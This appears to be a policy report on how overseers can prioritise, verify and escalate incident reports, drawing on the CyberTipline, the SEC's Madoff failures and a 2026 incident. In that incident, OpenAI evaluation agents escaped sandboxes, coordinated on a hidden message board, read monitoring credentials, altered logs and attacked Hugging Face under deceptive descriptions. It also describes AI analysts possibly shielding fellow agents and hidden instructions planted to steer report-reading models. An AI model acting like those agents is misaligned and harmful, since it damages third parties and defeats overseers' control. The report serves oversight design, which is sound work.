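The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023, nearly all from online platforms. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people who worked with the system or knew it well. They concluded that volume was only part of the problem, because the police also had no way to tell which of two similar reports to investigate first. Two reports could look almost identical, each describing one uploaded image, yet one would lead nowhere and the other would lead to a child whom the uploader was abusing.

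Platforms had made this harder by leaving important fields empty or filling them in wrongly. Many did not tick the box that marks an image as a meme, so officers spent time on images that people had shared in outrage or as a misguided joke. NCMEC considered only 49% of the reports from 2022 actionable.

The interviews also suggest what makes a report useful. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* lists the location of the suspect and the victim, the time of the incident, and the file or chat itself, not just a digital fingerprint of the file. Platforms also need to keep the evidence until the police request it. At the time, they had to preserve material for only 90 days, and many had deleted it before the police asked.

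NCMEC is reluctant to tell platforms how to improve their reports, because a court might then treat a platform's search as a government search that needed a warrant. An AI regulator probably has more freedom, so it should tell developers which facts about their own models to include.

#### Responses and the people they exclude

| Response | Evidence | Who might stop reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Stop paying for reports | Junk disappeared at curl, though AI tools were also improving | Independent researchers who need the income |
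| Require evidence, such as logs | People who handle CyberTipline reports said that it made them more useful | Victims who cannot see the system's logs, and employees who may not copy them |
| Verify identities | curl's bans failed because people could easily open new accounts, which suggests that verification would help | Whistleblowers and others who fear retaliation |
| Charge a deposit and return it for honest reports | None from curl or the CyberTipline | People with little money, and anyone unsure of being right |

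Requiring evidence has the best support, although that support comes from interviews rather than an experiment. An overseer could use these measures to decide how soon to read a report rather than whether to read it. A report from a verified engineer with logs attached would go to the front of the queue, while an anonymous report without logs would wait unless it matched the always-read list. A deposit could apply only after someone's tenth report in a month, which would deter people who send machine-written reports in bulk without charging a victim who files one report. Lawyers or charities could also vouch for whistleblowers who need to stay anonymous.

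### What people should still decide

Monitoring software misses many problems that people notice. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Engineers had adapted many of the monitors from older services, and users were often the ones who noticed that a model was giving bad answers. Monitors also produced more false alarms than people did (11.0% compared with 6.6%).

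Most of the serious incidents in the study were slow services or failed deployments, so the 38.3% does not measure how often monitors miss dangerous behaviour. It also excludes incidents that nobody noticed, and monitors may have improved in the nearly three years since. But people were still faster than one important monitor in July 2026, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its servers three days before OpenAI's internal tool raised an alert, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

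AI analysts then made serious mistakes in the investigation of that attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to 10,000 novels, which would take one person about 30 working years to read at six hours per novel. The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading.

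One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Others were too charitable about the attackers' intentions. During the attack, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The AI analyst that described this did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have been too critical, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

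Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators found no sign that the AI analysts were lying to protect other agents, but they couldn't rule it out. Better instructions reduced the errors somewhat. Wijk and colleagues believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. An overseer in the same position should use models from at least two developers and have people check the original passages behind every important finding.

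Someone could also write a report to manipulate the software that reads it. Chen and colleagues describe characters that are invisible on a screen but readable to a language model, and a code change that removes them. A company could use such characters to hide an instruction to rate its incident as minor. The characters are easy to remove, but the same instruction in ordinary text is harder to filter out.

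Software can safely extract facts, suggest duplicates and move reports up the queue, because a mistake in these jobs mostly costs time and staff can correct it later. People should make the following decisions:

- Whether to close a report that matches the always-read list or that the software cannot classify. A wrong closure may stay hidden until somebody is hurt.
- Whether to merge reports of severe harm, since a bad merge can make a second event disappear.
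- Whether a model's behaviour was deceptive or had permission. AI analysts made their most misleading errors on this question.
- Whether to change the categories and thresholds that the software uses. One poor choice could affect thousands of reports.
- Whether to stop a system or let it continue, because an official has to answer for the consequences.

An overseer with 100,000 minor complaints a year may have to let software close most of them. It should check the software as it would check a human first reader, with planted reports and a random sample of closed ones. If the software does badly on one type of harm, people should read those reports until it improves.

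## How the SEC failed to verify the complaints about Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran a respected Wall Street firm that traded shares for other brokers. He also managed money for investors, but this second business was a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing investors with new investors' money. It had grown to about $65 billion on paper by the time he confessed in December 2008, according to ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*.

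The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, had been receiving warnings about Madoff since 1992. Its inspector general, H. David Kotz, searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people to find out what had happened to them. He told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) that the SEC had received six substantive complaints. It had also conducted three examinations, in which inspectors check a firm's records, and two investigations by its Enforcement Division, whose lawyers can bring charges. Several of the complaints got past the first reader, unlike most of those about General Motors' ignition switches, and the SEC failed at a later stage.

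### The six complaints

| Received | Source | Allegation | Inquiry that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Information about an associate of Madoff | The associate offered "100%" safe investments with steady, high returns, and placed all the money with Madoff | An examination and an investigation |
| May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005 | Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst | Madoff's returns were impossible, and the final version called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" | None for the first two versions; an investigation for the third |
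| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager | Madoff could not be trading as many options as he claimed, and nobody could copy his results | An examination by the Washington office |
| April 2004 | Internal emails that SEC examiners found at another investment firm | Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trading | An examination by the New York office |
| October 2005 | An anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million | Madoff's secretive firm might be running a huge, sophisticated scheme | None |
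| December 2006, with more detail in March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | Madoff had mixed a client's assets with his firm's money, and kept two sets of records | None |

Madoff said he bought shares in large companies and used options to limit both gains and losses. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, and someone else must take the other side of the contract. One of the emails from 2004 explained step by step why this strategy was impossible on Madoff's scale. Too few options were traded on the exchange, and he could not have found enough firms willing to trade with him privately.

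#### The first inquiry stopped at an associate

In 1992 the SEC suspected that an associate of Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. The agency made sure the associate's customers got their money back, but it did not investigate Madoff, who made all the investment decisions. Kotz concluded that staff seemed not to have considered that Madoff might have repaid these customers with other clients' money. A Ponzi scheme can repay some investors in full as long as others leave their money in, so the repayment was weak evidence that the money had been safe.

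#### Two examinations looked for a familiar offence

The May 2003 complaint lay untouched for more than six months because no manager took responsibility for it, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), an audit for which the office hired outside consultants. The Washington examiners started work only in December, after the Enforcement Division sent them a separate tip about front-running, in which a broker buys shares for himself just before carrying out a customer's large order that will probably raise the price.

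The Washington team planned its whole examination around front-running because that was its area of expertise, although the hedge fund manager had not mentioned it. In January 2004 an SEC manager telephoned the hedge fund manager and discussed whether Madoff was carrying out his stated strategy at all, but the team did not change its plan. Some members never saw the complaint. Their supervisors then moved the team to a review of mutual funds, and it never went back to Madoff or wrote a closing report.

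The New York office waited eight months to act on the emails because it wanted a particular examiner who was thought to understand options. It did not ask other parts of the SEC for someone with the same knowledge. One examiner later recalled reading only "snippets" of the emails. The New York team also looked for front-running, and for cherry-picking, in which a manager gives the most profitable trades to favoured clients.

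Madoff gave the New York examiners several reasons to doubt him. He first said he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". He also said he had stopped using options after January 2004. This contradicted the emails, but the team dropped the subject. In June 2005 an examiner concluded that Madoff was not front-running and guessed that he had unusually good information about orders in Europe. The office closed the examination, although the supervisor later admitted that "we never found [out] why he was making those returns".

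The examiners should have become more suspicious when they ruled out front-running. It was their main explanation for Madoff's steady profits, so ruling it out made it more likely that the profits were entirely fabricated.

For a time, both offices had open examinations of Madoff without knowing about each other. The Washington team had not entered its examination in the SEC's tracking system. New York learned of it in May 2005 from Madoff himself, who said that the other team already had the information New York was requesting. Washington then sent over its papers, but these included no findings or list of open questions. (Warnings inside OpenAI were also split between teams in 2026.)

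#### The lawyers relied on the examiners

Markopolos's third complaint, sent in October 2005 and titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. Meaghan Cheung, a branch chief in the Enforcement Division, investigated it with a staff attorney and an examiner who had just worked on the New York examination. *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung*, a defence by her lawyers at Morvillo Abramowitz, says that when the investigators asked the examination team about the allegations, the examiners replied that they could already refute most of them and that Markopolos did not know Madoff traded in Europe.

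The SEC examiners had never verified any of Madoff's European trades. They relied on what he told them, and when they passed his claims on to the lawyers, the lawyers mistook them for inspection findings.

Most of the investigation then concerned whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the funds that sent him money had described his role properly. Staff turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence. Madoff agreed to register in 2006, and the lawyers decided to end the investigation. The SEC did not examine the newly registered business before he confessed.

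The formal recommendation to close the case came in November 2007, more than a year after the decision, and stated that staff had found no evidence of fraud. The complaint from the "concerned citizen" arrived after the decision but before the formal recommendation. For such situations, Kotz was considering a recommendation that staff properly assess new complaints even when they are about to close a case.

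### Records that Madoff did not control

The consultants told Kotz that the most critical step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme is to verify the trades through an independent third party. Two organisations could have verified most of Madoff's supposed share trades. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps central records of the securities that American brokers hold. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), now FINRA, supervised brokers and collected daily data on their trades.

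SEC staff approached an outside source, or thought about it, at least seven times:

| When | Source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | DTC | Staff obtained DTC's records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| December 2003 | NASD | Examiners drafted a request for trading data but never sent it, saying that the data would take too long to review |
| May 2005 | Barclays, which Madoff said cleared trades for his brokers in London | The bank replied that Madoff's account had no recent transactions and mentioned a British affiliate, which the examiners did not contact |
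| June 2005 | Funds that invested with Madoff | A supervisor told examiners not to contact them, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit |
| 2005–06 | NASD | It reported that Madoff held no options on the date in question, and the lawyers took no further steps |
| 2005–06 | European firms on the other side of Madoff's supposed trades | The lawyers drafted a letter and decided not to send it |
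| May 2006 | DTC | Madoff gave the lawyers his account number, and they did not check it |

Two of these sources sent back suspicious answers. The assistant director who received Barclays' answer assumed that Madoff had traded through a foreign broker, and the examiners did not recall seeing the answer. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* reprints this part of Kotz's summary and quotes Madoff as saying "I thought it was the end game, over" about the day he gave up his DTC account number.

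The consultants later ran the checks the SEC had not run. They chose 14 large companies and compared DTC's records for 26 January 2005 with the trade confirmations Madoff had sent to one fund, Fairfield Sentry.

| Shares in the 14 companies | Number |
|---|---|
| Held for Fairfield, according to Madoff's confirmations | 35,682,300 |
| Held by Madoff's whole firm, according to DTC | 90,200 |

Madoff had claimed almost 400 times as many shares for one client as his entire firm held at DTC. The consultants also examined four days of supposed trading for another client, Kingate. On each day, Kingate's volume in every stock they checked was at least twice the total Madoff's firm had reported to NASD. On 14 March 2005, Kingate's statements showed trades in 1,643,600 Oracle shares, while the firm had reported about 136,850.

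Other checks would have been less conclusive. The consultants could not verify Madoff's options trading because the data were incomplete. On some days Fairfield's whole portfolio was supposedly in US Treasury bills. Foreign institutions can also hold these, so an examiner who chose one of those days might have learned little. The claim about Europe could also have explained a shortage of American trades. However, few people trade American shares there before the US markets open, and an examiner who knew this would have had another reason to doubt Madoff.

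Kotz was confident that any of several outside checks would have exposed the fraud if staff had followed them through. The consultants were slightly more cautious, writing that further inquiry into the discrepancies would probably have uncovered the Ponzi scheme, or at least the fictitious trades. Even on their view, the SEC could have found strong evidence of fraud by comparing 14 pairs of numbers.

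### Choosing a check that separates two explanations

The DTC comparison was valuable because it could distinguish real trading from a Ponzi scheme. If Madoff was making real trades, whether honestly or by front-running, the shares had to be somewhere, most likely at DTC, whereas a Ponzi scheme would have few or none. Looking for front-running in Madoff's own documents could not settle this, because he could falsify them.

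Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. An investigator starts with the odds that the complaint is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

chance of this result if the complaint is true / chance of this result if it is false

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an SEC lawyer who has read the complaint thinks there is a 10% chance that Madoff is running a Ponzi scheme. She can ask Madoff for an explanation or ask the Depository Trust Company (DTC) what shares he holds there. A fraudster gives a plausible explanation 90% of the time, and an honest manager 95% of the time. DTC's records lack the shares that managers claim to hold for 95% of fraudsters, but also for 5% of honest managers, who keep them elsewhere.

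| Check and result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of fraud afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Madoff gives a plausible explanation | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| Madoff gives an implausible explanation | 2 | 18% |
| DTC's records contain the shares | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| DTC's records lack the shares | 19 | 68% |

A plausible answer from Madoff should hardly change her mind, however long he talks, but either answer from DTC would change it a great deal. At 68%, she would need more evidence before charging anyone, but she could not reasonably close the case.

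An overseer can apply the same method to most serious reports:

1. Write down the reporter's explanation and the most likely innocent one.
2. List the records that would exist under one explanation but not the other, and find out who else holds copies.
3. Choose the cheapest check whose results would differ clearly, and get the records directly from the outside holder.
4. Decide in advance which result would require further work, so that nobody can explain it away afterwards.
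5. Keep the case open until somebody who understands the subject has read the reply.

The SEC failed at different steps in 1992 and 2005. In 1992 it obtained the right kind of record, but from the wrong person. In 2005 it did not follow up on a reply from a suitable kind of source.

An outside check won't suit every report, since a trivial harm may not be worth even an hour and some records take months to obtain. But when an allegation is severe and its ranking by expected harm per hour depends on a tiny probability, a short preliminary check helps, and an outside check is often the best kind.

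Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and some were reassured that it had found no fraud. When an overseer closes a case, its closing note should therefore name the outside records that staff checked and any important ones they did not. The SEC's statement that it found no evidence of fraud would have meant much less to a later reader if the note had added that staff never asked the Depository Trust Company whether the shares existed.

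### The case for the defence

Cheung's lawyers argued that she had investigated seriously and in good faith, and that critics were judging her work with hindsight. Madoff had also deceived experienced investors for years. Representatives of Fairfield Greenwich, the group behind his largest client fund, told the SEC that they regularly audited his operations and had confirmed that he had custody of their money.

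Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were, but it explains only part of the failure. Kotz found that many private firms had seen the same signs and decided that investing with Madoff was unwise, although they had no power to demand information. Their decision was easier than the SEC's, since a firm can refuse to invest on a suspicion and the SEC needs evidence to bring a case. But the SEC can request a broker's records without proof of fraud. The examiners who found the internal emails in 2004 themselves thought these indicated "some suspicion as to whether Madoff is trading at all".

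The argument that Cheung trusted her colleagues is stronger. She had asked the people who had just inspected the firm, and they told her the allegations were mostly wrong. She also sought help from the SEC's economists, who were slow and ultimately unhelpful, and decided against asking its international office because of that office's reputation. These facts support her lawyers' claim that the failure was systemic. HousingWire's *OIG Uncovers SEC Enforcement Issues in Securities Fraud* describes another audit, in which Enforcement staff generally said that the SEC lacked guidance on how to analyse complaints. Even so, Cheung's team had a DTC account number and did not use it.

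Her lawyers also cited the SEC's duty to keep investigations confidential. This is a reasonable objection to interviewing dozens of Madoff's clients, because a rumour could ruin an honest firm, but a much weaker objection to requesting records from DTC or NASD, which routinely handled confidential information about brokers.

#### Workload and incentives

By 2009, the SEC was receiving hundreds of thousands of tips, complaints and referrals a year. That volume might help explain why Markopolos's first two submissions led to no inquiry, but it cannot explain why the SEC failed to verify the four complaints, out of six, that did lead to one.

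Staff shortages hindered the SEC's work on the complaints. Cheung's branch, which also had to work on collecting old debts, had only one attorney left after two took maternity leave. In Washington, the Madoff examination lapsed because supervisors needed the team elsewhere, and the examiners said they lacked time to review the NASD data.

More staff would have shortened these delays, but they would not have uncovered the fraud if they too had looked for front-running and taken Madoff's word for his trades. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing published as *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Senator Richard Shelby said that the SEC "does not know how to use the information and resources it already has". His criticism was largely fair, because the SEC spent months interviewing Madoff and reading his documents when checking a sample of DTC's records would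 have taken far less work.

Neither Kotz's testimony nor the audit of the examinations attributes any decision about Madoff to the SEC rewarding staff for quick, simple cases, which is another possible excuse. Kotz's office did survey Enforcement staff about performance measurement, among other subjects.

#### Madoff's reputation

Madoff had served on SEC advisory committees, and his niece later married an SEC official who had worked on examinations. Kotz found no evidence that this relationship, pressure from senior officials or money had influenced the inquiries. Cheung's lawyers denied that Madoff's reputation had affected her investigation.

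Madoff's reputation probably made people less suspicious. Kotz told the Senate that junior and midlevel staff had been "too trusting" and that many people did not believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme (The Washington Times, 2009). The best protection against this bias is to require the outside check for every serious allegation of a given type, so that staff do not have to decide whether an eminent person deserves it. A standing rule also lets examiners request records without accusing anyone of lying.

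### How the SEC changed its handling of tips

In August 2009, the SEC announced an Office of Market Intelligence to collect, assess, refer and track tips. It also built a single database for tips, complaints and referrals, so staff in one office could see what another had received. At least two attorneys evaluate each submission, according to the National Law Review, and the office sends those that deserve more work to a regional office or a specialist unit.

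Kotz was considering recommending that someone experienced in the subject review each tip before the SEC decides to take no action. This would have been more useful to Markopolos than review by a second lawyer, since two lawyers may both fail to understand an argument about options.

The consultants made 37 recommendations about examinations, and the examinations unit accepted them all. These would have changed the Madoff cases most:

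- Examiners must verify a sample of trades or balances with an independent party whenever there is a specific allegation of fraud.
- The plan for an examination must cover every potential violation in the complaint, and the closing report must give a finding on each one.
- Staff must explain to the unit's director why they have not assessed a tip within 30 days. They must also report any justified examination that has not begun within 60 days.
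- A team that leaves an examination for more urgent work must return and finish it.

The first rule directly addresses the decisive omission. The time limits would have brought the 2003 and 2004 complaints to the director months earlier, but the director could still have approved an examination of the wrong offence.

Congress added financial rewards in 2010. A whistleblower whose original information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10–30% of the money collected. In the year to September 2021, the SEC received 12,200 whistleblower tips, 76% more than the year before, and awarded more than $564 million to 108 people. *SEC Highlights Spike in Whistleblower Tips in Fiscal Year 2021* adds that cases based on whistleblowers' information had by then led to orders for nearly $5 billion in penalties.

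These figures show that whistleblowers help the SEC bring large cases, but they don't measure how many good tips it still misses or how long people wait for someone to read theirs. Awards also increase the number of tips, so an overseer that offers them needs enough skilled readers to handle junk reports like those that curl's rewards attracted.

The system still had faults more than a decade after Madoff's confession. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *The SEC Can Further Strengthen the Tips, Complaints, and Referrals Program* (2021), audit No. 566, made five recommendations. It emerged during the audit that the SEC's ombudsman, who helps investors deal with the agency, had told about 300 investors to submit their fraud claims themselves, although the rules required her to enter them in the database. When questioned, she produced a spreadsheet that falsely credited her office with entries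 made by others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former SEC Ombudsman Misled Congress and IG, Probe Alleges*.

A shared database can connect only the reports that staff put into it. Some of the 300 investors may have filed again, but others probably assumed they had already told the SEC. An overseer can test whether reports from each channel reach the database by sending planted ones to its press office, complaints line and individual staff members.

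### Outside records for AI incidents

An AI developer controls most of the evidence about its own models, much as Madoff controlled his clients' statements. The developer may be entirely honest and still be wrong, because a model can falsify the logs that the developer relies on, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. But an agent that acts on the outside world usually leaves traces in somebody else's records:

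| Developer's statement | Outside record | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| "We stopped the agent at noon on Monday" | The cloud provider's records of running machines and network traffic | The agent's machines were still sending data on Tuesday |
| "It read only public files" | The affected company's access logs | The agent downloaded private files |
| "It published harmless test packages" | The software registry's copies of the packages | Some packages contain code that steals passwords |
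| "The fault affected one customer" | Logs from three other customers using the same version | Their agents took the same unauthorised action |

Suppose a developer makes the first statement after one of its agents escapes from a test environment. The overseer could interview the developer's engineers for a week, or it could ask the cloud provider when the machines stopped sending data. If the machines stopped at noon, the statement is more credible, although a copy of the agent might still be running on another company's computers. The overseer would have to check for that separately, just as an SEC examiner would have had to follow up the claim about Europe.

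The overseer must also confirm that the outside record is beyond the developer's control. Some developers run their models in their own data centres, and others rent computers from a company that has invested in the developer. An overseer who gets the cloud provider's records through the developer repeats the SEC's 1992 mistake. An agent with administrator access may also be able to alter logs in its developer's cloud account or on a server it has attacked. Network records that the provider keeps separately are safer.

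Affected companies are often the easiest to ask, because they want to know what happened and may already have investigated. They may exaggerate their losses if they hope for compensation, but overseers can still learn from the companies' logs when an agent entered and which files it took.

Many overseers cannot compel a cloud provider or an affected company to hand over records, and privacy law may limit what these companies can share voluntarily. A narrow question is easier for them to answer than a request for everything. For example, a provider can answer "Did these 12 machines send any data after noon on Monday?" with a yes or no, without revealing any customer's conversations. On the day a report arrives, the overseer should also ask the provider to preserve the relevant logs, before deciding whether to investigate, because companies routinely delete old logs.

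## Escalation rules and who can stop a dangerous activity

An outside check can take days, and an AI agent can do a lot of damage in that time, so somebody may have to stop the agent before investigators know what happened. The first person to see a warning often lacks the authority to stop the agent, or does not realise how serious the warning is. An escalation rule sets out in advance who must be told about a warning and what they must do.

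### The parts of an escalation rule

A laboratory might write this rule for its evaluations:

> If an agent reaches the internet during an evaluation in an environment meant to block it, the monitoring system calls the duty security engineer. If she does not answer within ten minutes, it calls her deputy. If he does not answer within another ten, it stops the evaluation. Either of them may stop the evaluation immediately. Only the head of safety may restart it, after reading an account of what happened.

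The rule has five parts, and a laboratory that leaves one out will have a different problem in each case:

- The trigger is something the agent did. If the trigger were "serious misbehaviour", the engineer would first have to decide what counts as serious, perhaps at three in the morning.
- A particular person gets the call. When a message goes to a whole team, everyone may assume that a colleague is dealing with it.
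- She has ten minutes to answer. Without a limit, she could reasonably finish her other work first.
- The evaluation stops if nobody answers. Otherwise the rule fails whenever two people are asleep or on a flight.
- Two people can stop the evaluation, but only one can restart it. A mistaken stop usually costs a few hours, while a mistaken restart lets the danger continue after everyone has stopped worrying about it.

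### How OpenAI handled its warnings in 2026

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating with other agents on an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using the message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They may have had good reasons, but *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a LessWrong commentary, criticizes the company's report for including none of its employees' reasoning, which makes the decision hard to judge.

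The agents' activity then overloaded an internal software service, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The leaders handling the incident did not know that the message board existed or why the agents' messages mattered, so they repaired the service without dealing with the agents' behaviour. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access.

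The attack on Hugging Face was at its worst from 11 to 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attackers had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert, about unusual use of credentials, led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation runs. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

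The last column of this table is a judgement based on what staff did, not on the wording of OpenAI's rules at the time.

| Date | Warning | Response | What a better rule would have supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July incident did not know the significance of these observations | A trigger, and a named person to tell |
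| 27 June | An alert led responders to the message board | On-call staff let the evaluation continue | A clear condition for stopping |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after a service failed | Staff repaired the service, and evaluations soon resumed | Approval to restart from someone who knew about the earlier warnings |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual use of credentials | Staff investigated and began stopping the runs | Little, but the attack on Hugging Face had peaked six days earlier |

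The 27 June decision looks like the worst mistake, because the responders had found the message board and had two weeks to prevent the attack. But stopping the evaluation that day might only have delayed the attack, since the agents soon resumed the same activity after the repair in early July interrupted it. OpenAI also needed to find out why its agents had behaved this way and change something before restarting the evaluations.

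The people who understood the message board and the people handling the July incident had not combined what they knew, just as two SEC offices had not when they examined Madoff at the same time. No manager is known to have suppressed any of these warnings. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in its blog post of the same day that they "should" have.

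### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced a new procedure on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors examine what a model does and, where available, its written reasoning, and are meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

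In June, on-call staff had to decide whether there was enough reason to stop. To continue under the new rule, they would have needed proof that the alarm was false. They could not have had it, because they had found real agents using a real message board.

Whether the rule would have applied depends on how the monitors had ranked the alert. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a list of triggers, still in development, that will set the response for each level of severity. The list includes attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, so the observations from late May would match it. A laboratory that wants fewer interruptions could weaken the rule by classifying more alerts as moderate, without changing the rule's wording.

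The rule still depends on somebody answering an alert. CyberScoop reported that unresolved problems would automatically pause the work, but according to OpenAI's documents, people are expected to pause it. The company is building a system to end evaluations when nobody responds. Until that system works, an agent could keep running all night if an alert goes unanswered.

Even if everyone meets the targets, an hour can pass between the monitors flagging a problem and the pause. That would have been fast enough in July, if OpenAI is right that its present monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident, so this is a weak test of how the monitoring will handle unfamiliar behaviour. Before the attack, OpenAI did not run its monitors of models' reasoning on these evaluations. It now requires them for all training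 by trial and error and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that models' written reasoning is not always a reliable account of their goals. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. During the July incident, agents read stored credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A laboratory should therefore keep the controls that stop an evaluation on a separate system that the agents cannot reach.

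### When a pause is worth its cost

A simple test can show whether a rule like this is too cautious. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm that a pause would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of the pause. The overseer should pause when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *H*

Suppose that pausing an evaluation for a day costs $50,000 in idle computers and staff time, and would prevent $20 million of damage if the warning is real. The laboratory should pause if the probability that the warning is real is above 1 in 400, because it would break even with 399 false alarms for every real danger. A responder who waits until she thinks the danger is more likely than not will wait far too long.

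She may also have a cheaper option, such as cutting the agents' network access and letting them continue. Suppose this costs $5,000 and avoids 80% of the harm. The table gives the expected benefit of each choice minus its cost, compared with doing nothing.

| Probability that the danger is real | Cut network access | Pause completely | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −$3,400 | −$48,000 | Continue |
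| 0.1% | $11,000 | −$30,000 | Cut access |
| 1% | $155,000 | $150,000 | Cut access, narrowly |
| 5% | $795,000 | $950,000 | Pause |

Cutting access is best when *p*, the probability that a severe alert points to a real danger, is between about 0.03% and 1.1%, and a complete pause is best above that. Responders cannot estimate such small probabilities during a phone call, so managers should estimate *p* from their records beforehand and turn the result into a rule. If five of the last 500 severe alerts pointed to real dangers, *p* is about 1% for the next one. This estimate holds until the monitor or the models change.

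*H* should include only the harm that this pause would prevent. If 50 copies of the same agent are running elsewhere, stopping one evaluation may prevent very little harm, so the responder needs the authority to stop all of them. OpenAI is developing tools to find and stop evaluations across the company by agent or task type.

*C* can include injuries as well as money. Nobody depends on the result of a cybersecurity test, so stopping one is safe. Stopping an agent that sends out ambulances could kill someone unless dispatchers are ready to take over. For such a system, the rule should transfer control to people and specify how many must be on duty, and the operator should rehearse the handover before an emergency.

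Most of the published costs of OpenAI's new approach are much larger than the cost of a one-day pause. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI attributed the two-week pause partly to the abilities of Astra, a model that was not involved, so an earlier response in June would not have prevented all of these costs. But it might have made the investigation unnecessary, and stopping one evaluation costs much less than stopping most of a company's research.

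Responders usually weigh these consequences differently than the company would. An engineer who pauses a run by mistake has to explain the delay to irritated colleagues, whereas if she lets a doubtful run continue, probably nothing will go wrong. A default rule helps her because she can say that she followed it. Managers can also help by judging each pause on what she knew at the time, and by treating a long series of false alarms as a reason to improve the monitor.

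### Warnings about dangerous people

When a warning concerns a user rather than a model, the company that sees it can close the user's account but cannot remove the danger, because only the police or other local services can find the person.

#### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Canadian police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, which the company has confirmed. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered referring it to the police but found no "credible and imminent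 planning", which the company's threshold for referral required.

About a dozen OpenAI employees looked at the shooter's ChatGPT account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm campaigning against OpenAI over the shooting, and its version of events relies on press reports. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed only that OpenAI had contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

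There is a serious case for a high threshold. Many people write about violence because they are angry, frightened or working on a novel, and a company that reports them passes their private conversations to the state. OpenAI argued that unannounced police visits could distress young people. Users who expect a visit may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could direct them to help.

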